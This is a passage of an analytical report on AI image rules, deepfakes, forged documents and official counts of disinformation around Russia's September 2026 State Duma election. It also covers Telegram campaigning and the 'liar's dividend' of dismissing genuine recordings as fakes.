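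The ban affects some parties more than others because they differ in how much their campaigns rely on dead figures. Russian Election Monitor's *Update on Preparations for the State Duma Vote* (June 2026) reports that the measure is widely seen as aimed at the KPRF and the nationalist LDPR. The KPRF has long used Lenin and Stalin to rally its voters. The LDPR's best-known figure is still its founder, Vladimir Zhirinovsky, who died in 2022. United Russia can show President Putin as long as he consents.

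According to the same update, the amendments came from deputies of United Russia, the LDPR, A Just Russia and New People, but none came from the KPRF. The LDPR's involvement is evidence against the idea that the law targeted that party, unless its deputies misjudged the effect or had other reasons to support the bill. The KPRF is a more plausible target, since it had unsuccessfully defended the use of AI in campaigning.

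Russian Election Monitor also reports that the communists challenged the restrictions in the Supreme Court without success. It is unclear exactly what they challenged. Only the Constitutional Court can strike down a federal law, so this may have been a further appeal over the Chelyabinsk leaflet.

The May 2026 law took fewer legal rights from the KPRF than this account suggests, because the old ban already covered images of dead people. But if commissions had been allowing images of Lenin anyway, the party lost a practical advantage when they stopped. United Russia gained from the law's consent exception, which lets it use Putin's portrait in a campaign in which he is not a candidate. Other parties can now show their living supporters too, but none has a supporter as useful to its campaign as Putin is to United Russia's.

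Neither the Tyumen nor the Pskov case involved United Russia, but this is weak evidence of favouritism. Two cases are very few for a country with more than 80 regions, and newspapers might never have reported a rejected United Russia leaflet, particularly if the party quietly reprinted it. A fair comparison would need the regional commissions' decisions on all parties and data on how often United Russia used pictures that broke the same rule.

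Other laws on images did far more harm to the opposition than this one. Courts can punish people for displaying "extremist symbols", and those found guilty may not stand for election for a year. Russian Election Monitor names ten Yabloko politicians, three of them from Pskov, whom the authorities barred in this period, and says the cases rested on old social-media posts with pictures of Alexei Navalny. Two KPRF members in the Omsk region lost the right to stand over a photograph from a 2019 protest against Facebook, whose parent company Russia declared extremist in 2022.

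### AI in the campaign

Vedomosti, another business daily, expected parties to make little use of AI in their campaigning. It wrote in its August article *Why Neural Networks Will Not Be Used Widely in Campaigning on the Eve of the Elections* (2026) that AI had become a tool for fighting opponents. The article was partly a forecast, because the official campaign period had begun only two days earlier.

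The law leaves parties little reason to use AI pictures in material they sign. It forbids AI-generated images of cheerful families and crowds, which would be the most useful to them, and a candidate who could lawfully use an avatar can be photographed instead. Parties can still use AI to write slogans or analyse voters' complaints, because the image rules don't cover these uses, and nobody outside the party would notice them.

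In November, Vedomosti reported in *Experts Assess the Influence of AI on the 2026 Elections* (2026) that voters had already learned to recognise low-quality AI content. If so, a low-quality AI video could make a party look careless even if the video was legal.

People who attack an opponent anonymously already ignore the older rules, so a missing consent form adds nothing to their risk. The law therefore discourages AI in signed material but has little effect on unsigned material, which would help explain the pattern Vedomosti described. Parties might have behaved in much the same way without the law, since a traceable fake of a rival was already risky before May.

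The cases in Tyumen and Pskov fit this pattern. Both concerned registered parties and pictures that could not have misled a voter, and one of the pictures had nothing to do with AI. During the voting, Pamfilova was still warning about a different kind of material, singling out AI fakes about the vote itself as a real danger, according to the state broadcaster Vesti.

The documented uses of the new image rules in these months were against ordinary illustrations. The law may have deterred some deceptive fakes, but a misleading AI video that a party dropped before release would leave no trace. The police may also have dealt with deceptive material under Article 56 or the criminal law.

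### Telegram

The image rules apply online as well as in print, as the order to Yabloko shows. Online, how easily they can be enforced depends on the platform, and Telegram was the hardest. Roskomnadzor had been restricting access to it since 10 February. In April only about 30% of requests reached Telegram's servers, yet it had an estimated 65 million daily users in Russia, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia allows Telegram campaigning for Duma elections despite platform's formal blocking* (2026). Many of them needed VPN software to get around the restrictions.

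The CEC told Vedomosti in April that candidates could campaign on Telegram. According to Meduza's *Russia's Central Election Commission says candidates can campaign on Telegram*, it argued that the law lets candidates choose the forms and methods of their campaigns and distribute material freely online. But www1.ru's *Central Election Commission Allows Campaigning for State Duma Elections on Telegram* adds that the commission made an exception for platforms to which Roskomnadzor had restricted access. Taken literally, this exception would cancel the permission, since Roskomnadzor had restricted access to Telegram. The parties that answered Vedomosti did not take it that way. The KPRF said it would campaign "everywhere", New People said it would continue on Telegram, and United Russia said it used every method the law did not prohibit.

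In early March the Federal Antimonopoly Service, which enforces advertising law, said that advertising on Telegram appeared to be illegal. On 25 March it promised not to penalise anyone for it before the end of 2026, a period that included the election. Lawyers still saw no legal way to pay for Telegram advertising from a campaign account. One of them, Oleg Zakharov, expected much of the campaigning there to be hidden advertising instead of official campaign material.

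Hidden advertising avoids nearly every check in Russian campaign law. A party that posts a video on its own channel pays nothing for the space and can still send the commission a copy. But it cannot lawfully pay a popular channel to carry the video, so it must either go without or break the law by paying the owner privately. A post paid for this way doesn't name the customer or come with a consent form.

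Asking Roskomnadzor for help achieves little in such a case. The regulator had already restricted the whole messenger, and people reading it through a VPN would probably not have noticed a restriction on one post.

In October, Vedomosti's *Digital Restrictions Did Not Prevent Party Competition on the Internet* (2026) reported that the restrictions had not stopped parties from competing online. It also found that printed campaign material remained in demand. The commissions' checks work best on print.

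## September 2026: the deepfakes reported during the vote

On 19 September, the second day of voting, Pamfilova said that various deepfakes were spreading and that there would be more. She discussed two AI videos with journalists that day, an absurd clip of a rapper and a demonstration by election officials. Most of the attempts at deception reported in any detail involved forged documents, fake accounts and imitation websites, which can all be made without AI.

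### The forecasts

In May, Alexander Kharichev, who heads the presidential administration's department for monitoring and analysing social processes, said AI would become an important part of election campaigns. www1.ru reported his remark alongside a warning from the Federation Council that AI could produce provocative material during the voting. By 23 July, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta, Senator Dzhabarov was saying that Western countries had launched a large interference campaign and that Russia would repel every information attack.

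These forecasts are hard to check afterwards. "Provocative" could describe a genuine video of ballot stuffing as well as a fake, and Dzhabarov could treat few fakes as proof of good defences and many as proof of a big attack.

Experts disagreed about how much harm to expect. Andrei Tsepelev, deputy director of Dialog Regions, said fakes could not destroy Russians' trust in elections because people had their own experience of taking part, the legal news agency RAPSI reported on 9 September. The next day Tatar-inform cited another expert who considered AI deepfakes the main threat to the openness and legitimacy of the vote.

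Tsepelev's organisation tracks deepfakes, so it had little reason to play them down. His argument holds for what voters see themselves, such as the queue, the ballot paper and the box. It is weaker for the count and for distant polling stations, which most people know only from official results and other people's videos. They could not check a fake video of ballot stuffing there against their own experience.

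### Could intruders alter live video?

On 17 September, the day before voting began, Pamfilova said that intruders could now change the picture from a polling station in real time. After an "unauthorised intrusion", she said, AI would show a person there doing something completely different from what he was really doing. According to Parlamentskaya Gazeta, she added that the commission had already recorded substituted images and AI-falsified videos at earlier elections. None of the reports by that newspaper, the state broadcaster RT or the news site Lenta.ru described a specific case.

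To carry out the attack, an intruder would first have to break into the camera, the network that carries its picture or the server that sends it to viewers. They would then have to intercept the stream and replace it with an altered version without a noticeable delay. The software would need to change the movements of a whole body, which is harder than swapping a face, while keeping the ballot box, shadows and bystanders consistent. A fixed camera would make this easier because the background hardly changes. The intruder would also have to alter or delete any original recording stored elsewhere, or the commission could compare it with the altered stream.

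All this is plausible with the AI of 2026, but a forger has little reason to do it. It is much easier to copy genuine footage, alter it and post it as a leaked recording, because this requires no intrusion or real-time processing. A forger could also generate the whole scene, since few viewers know what a particular polling station looks like inside.

If the commission keeps the original recording, it can quickly expose an altered copy. It could also let outsiders check copies by publishing a digital fingerprint of each recording when the polls close. A fingerprint is a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. It would not reveal tampering before the commission computed the fingerprint.

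That limit matters because someone could use the same software to hide real ballot stuffing as well as to fake it. A person with legitimate access to the video system would not need to break in, but Pamfilova spoke only of intruders. RT reported that she also promised video surveillance in every region, but cameras can reassure sceptics only if they trust the people who control the recordings.

On 19 September, according to Vesti, Pamfilova said that a powerful cyberattack on Moscow's online voting platform was continuing and that the defences were holding. The reported attack is not evidence that anyone altered video from a polling station.

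The May 2026 law would rarely apply to such an attack, because surveillance footage is not normally campaign material. Breaking into the system could be a crime under existing rules on unlawful access to computer information, whether or not the intruder used AI.

### The videos and forgeries

At a briefing on 19 September, Pamfilova showed an AI-generated video in which the American rapper Kanye West seems to vote in the State Duma election. An alien and a pensioner with a hippopotamus also come to vote. Vesti reported that she dismissed the video as pure virtual rubbish. She said the human mind was digging itself a very deep hole and that she hoped humanity would come to its senses in time.

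The clip is best classed as satire, although its maker and original purpose are unclear. The hippopotamus makes it obvious that the clip is fake, even to a viewer who could believe that West visited a Russian polling station. The clip still shows one danger of deepfakes, because anyone who can fake a recognisable foreigner's visit to a polling station could also do it without the hippopotamus, and some viewers might believe that version.

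The image rules probably did not apply to the clip because, as Vesti described it, it did not support or oppose any candidate. In campaign material, the clip would have been illegal because West is not a Russian citizen, so the consent exception could not cover him, and the pensioner is presumably an invented person. The hippopotamus would have been lawful.

The St Petersburg election commission made the other video, a joke deepfake of its own chair. Pamfilova presented it as a demonstration of the potential for manipulation, according to Vesti.

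She also said at the commission's information centre that deepfakes were already appearing during the vote. The state news agency RIA Novosti reported this in one sentence, without a number or an example. RT quoted her the same day as calling the danger "very high". Deepfakes may well have circulated during the three days of national voting, since Dialog Regions had found hundreds in 2025. But it is unclear from her statement whether the ones she meant were jokes, like the two videos she discussed, or serious attempts to deceive voters.

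The clearest attempt at deception used forged documents. On 17 September Lenta.ru reported that decrees forcing men to vote at military enlistment offices were fake. The next day, Vesti reported a fake call to come to an enlistment office for the election, probably part of the same hoax. With Russia at war, a man who believed this might well stay at home. Vedomosti also reported a CEC warning about fake letters that demanded a halt to election preparations. A forger could use AI to write such documents but needs only a word processor and a copied letterhead.

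In another case, a blogger who had left Russia posted a real video and alleged violations at polling station No. 2054 in the southern city of Krasnodar. The blogger claimed that people could open and reseal the secure bags used there without leaving visible traces. Parlamentskaya Gazeta reported that Alexei Peskov, who helps lead election monitoring for the Public Chamber, a state-backed advisory body, said a check had shown the video was old and unrelated to this election.

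| Item | Type | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Kanye West, the alien and the hippopotamus | Satire, which Pamfilova used as an illustration | AI generated the video |
| St Petersburg commission's video of its chair | Demonstration | A deepfake |
| Deepfakes Pamfilova mentioned without examples | Impossible to classify | Deepfakes, according to Pamfilova |
| Decrees and calls to vote at enlistment offices | Attempted deception | Unknown |
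| Letters demanding a halt to preparations | Attempted deception | Unknown |
| Krasnodar video about resealed bags | Misleading if the blogger presented old footage as new | Officials did not allege any |

The May 2026 law would have done little against any of these items. The enlistment-office hoax may have kept people from voting, but it did not promote a party and, judging by the reports, did not show a face or use a voice.

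### What officials counted

Officials gave several figures for false or hostile material. Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *CEC Identifies More Than 300,000 Fakes Aimed at Discrediting the Elections* (2026) gives the largest. RIA Novosti reported Roskomnadzor's numbers, Vesti a count by the State Duma's commission on foreign interference, and RT the number of criminal cases.

| Figure | Source and date | What it covers |
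|---|---|---|
| More than 300,000 | Pamfilova, 26 August | "Fake statements" on all networks, with no counting method given |
| More than 6,000 | Roskomnadzor, 20 September | Items of false "socially significant" information that site owners removed or the agency blocked |
| More than 2,000 | Roskomnadzor, 20 September | Calls for extremist activity that site owners removed or the agency blocked |
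| Nearly 400 | Roskomnadzor, 20 September | Calls to join unauthorised events that site owners removed or the agency blocked |
| More than 200 | State Duma commission, 20 September | "Informational occasions" that the commission linked to foreign centres |
| 22 | Pamfilova, 19 September | Criminal cases connected with the elections |

None of these figures is a count of deepfakes. Pamfilova's is about 50 times Roskomnadzor's number for false information, although she gave hers more than three weeks earlier. If both had counted the same thing, the authorities would have dealt with only about 2% of it. Her figure probably included reposts and comments, while a single removal can take down a page that thousands of people have shared. Her figure is very unlikely to refer to separate deepfakes, since Dialog Regions found only 627 in all of 2025.

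Roskomnadzor's figures, which cover the period since the start of the campaign, are more useful because each item corresponds to an official action. They include both removed material and material to which the agency restricted access, according to RIA Novosti's quotation of Alexander Izhko, the Roskomnadzor official who presented them. Some headlines mentioned only the removals.

The numbers measure what the authorities acted against, which depends on what they look for and consider false. A call to join an unauthorised protest may contain nothing false. Izhko did not list breaches of the image rules as a category, so his figures do not measure how often anyone enforced those rules online.

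The 22 criminal cases are also a poor measure of deepfakes, because they could concern ballot stuffing, damage to equipment or a fight at a polling station. Even one prosecution of an anonymous deepfake maker would show that investigators had identified the person, which is the hardest part of enforcing any of these rules.

### Who was behind the material

Officials mostly blamed people abroad. In August Pamfilova said "Western enemies" had allocated huge sums to fuel speculation about the election. She also accused Russians who had left the country of earning money by slandering it, Parlamentskaya Gazeta reported.

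Izhko, who gave the most concrete account, said that Roskomnadzor was recording interference from outside, including phishing sites disguised as official ones, bots and fake social-media accounts of political parties. He also mentioned spam, false reports of hacked infrastructure, and masses of fake comments under election news to make discontent look widespread. According to RIA Novosti, he said the aim was to discredit and disrupt the elections, but he did not name a country.

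These methods are familiar from covert influence campaigns, and several are plainly deceptive, but domestic rivals and ordinary fraudsters can use them too. A phishing site, for example, might exist to steal passwords or bank details. To attribute one to a foreign state, investigators would need evidence such as payment records, server data or links to accounts they had already identified. Izhko's public account included no such evidence, only conclusions.

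Vasily Piskarev, who chairs the State Duma commission, used a much looser category. His Russian term, translated above as "informational occasion", means something like a news hook. Vesti quoted him as saying that foreign centres of influence had used more than 200 of these against regional campaigns before the voting. He said the main targets were residents of the republics and of the "new regions", Russia's term for the Ukrainian territories it claims to have annexed. His examples included Bashkiria, Buryatia, Dagestan and Tatarstan.

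Vedomosti's *Piskarev Reports 200 Planted Stories about the Elections from Abroad* (2026) described the material as information planted to influence Russia's elections and gave the count as of the end of 20 September. The two reports therefore leave some doubt about whether the figure covers only regional campaigns or the whole election.

Piskarev said that the material focused on the war in Ukraine and on social and economic conditions, and that exiled media and people designated as foreign agents helped spread it. An opposition campaign would raise the same subjects. An exiled newspaper's accurate article about prices in Buryatia could apparently count as an attempt to influence the election. Vesti reported that Piskarev's commission had also objected in August to online courses for "pseudo-observers". Such courses may have had political aims, but training people to observe a count does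 not falsify it.

On 7 September Piskarev said the commission had sent material on Western media projects to the Prosecutor General's Office. According to Vesti, he claimed that the projects' organisers had used them to interfere in the 2024 presidential election and had relaunched them in August. The submission was a request for official action and does not establish that anybody broke the law.

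Foreign involvement is still plausible because Russia was at war, but a motive doesn't show who made a particular fake. Officials also grouped forgery, fraud and unwelcome reporting together.

### The liar's dividend

Warnings about deepfakes can make people more careful, but they can also increase the liar's dividend, the advantage someone gains by dismissing a genuine recording as AI-made.

Without other evidence, a viewer who thinks that one in 20 videos of ballot stuffing is fake should be about 95% confident that a new one is real. If officials persuade the viewer that half are fake, confidence in the same video should fall to 50%. The missing count of deepfakes matters because the right starting figure depends on the share of such videos that really are fake. Voters had several large official numbers, but none gave that share.

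Other evidence can reduce the dividend. A second phone may have filmed the same event from a different angle, the commission's own camera may have recorded it, a witness may give a statement, or the box may contain more ballots than there are voters on the list. An official who calls the video AI-made then has to explain that evidence too.

The Krasnodar video does not fit the pattern. Peskov said it was old, which anyone can check by finding an earlier copy. Long before AI made footage easy to fake, officials could dismiss awkward videos as old, staged or filmed elsewhere. Even if the video is old, the blogger's claim that people could reseal the bags would remain relevant if that type of bag were still in use.

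Peskov's other examples of attempts to misinform voters and monitors that day were disputes about facts or rules. A candidate in St Petersburg had objected that the chair of polling station No. 457 stayed there after it closed. Peskov replied that observers had attended the closing and that photographs and video showed a correct procedure, Parlamentskaya Gazeta reported. So officials still expected the public to accept video as evidence when it supported them, two days after Pamfilova had said that intruders could alter it live. That is reasonable if both sides can examine the original recording, but much less so if only officials can.

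The dispute in Pskov was about who could be inside polling stations to record anything. A party's regional branch complained that the city's election commission had refused to admit 30 observers for a candidate. Peskov said that observers were present at all 567 polling stations and that nobody had turned any away. He also said that the law required a list of observers three days before voting and that the commission had received details of only four from that candidate. This suggests that the disagreement was about paperwork and that some of the 30 may have been unable to observe, so calling the complaint disinformation goes too far.

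Observers chosen by a rival candidate have a stronger reason to film violations than observers chosen by a state-backed body. If the candidate's observers cannot enter polling stations, there are fewer independent recordings to confirm or refute a suspicious clip. This increases the "liar's dividend", the ability to dismiss real footage as fake.

Officials acknowledged some violations. On 20 September RIA Novosti reported that Pamfilova had described ballot stuffing at a polling station in Mari El, a republic on the Volga, as blatant. Parlamentskaya Gazeta also reported an opened safe and a torn seal. These admissions are evidence that the authorities did not automatically blame AI for every sign of fraud, but they do not show how the authorities treated violations they did not admit.

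People who fear that Russian officials will dismiss genuine footage as AI-made are inferring this from the officials' interests and repeated warnings. Neither the Krasnodar case nor the Mari El case shows officials doing so. Measuring the problem would require collecting the videos of alleged violations from the three days of voting, establishing which were authentic, and comparing the result with what the commissions said about each.

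### After the vote

On 17 September, before voting started, Parlamentskaya Gazeta reported that the CEC would prepare proposals for further changes to election law. The announcement did not necessarily concern AI, since every large election raises technical questions about voting and counting.

If the commission returns to deepfakes, the most obvious gap in the rules is still fake footage of violations, which Pamfilova has warned about since 2025. A new rule could ban presenting fabricated video of a polling station as real, even if the video isn't campaign material. Unlike the image rules, it would target deception directly, and the Kanye West clip would be lawful under it.

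Such a rule would also create a conflict of interest, because the election commissions would decide whether footage used to accuse them of fraud is fake. If they wrongly judged a genuine recording to be fake, the observer who published it could be punished, and that risk could deter people from publishing real evidence of fraud. An independent forensic examination would reduce the risk, especially if the accused could obtain the polling station's original recording and commission their own expert.
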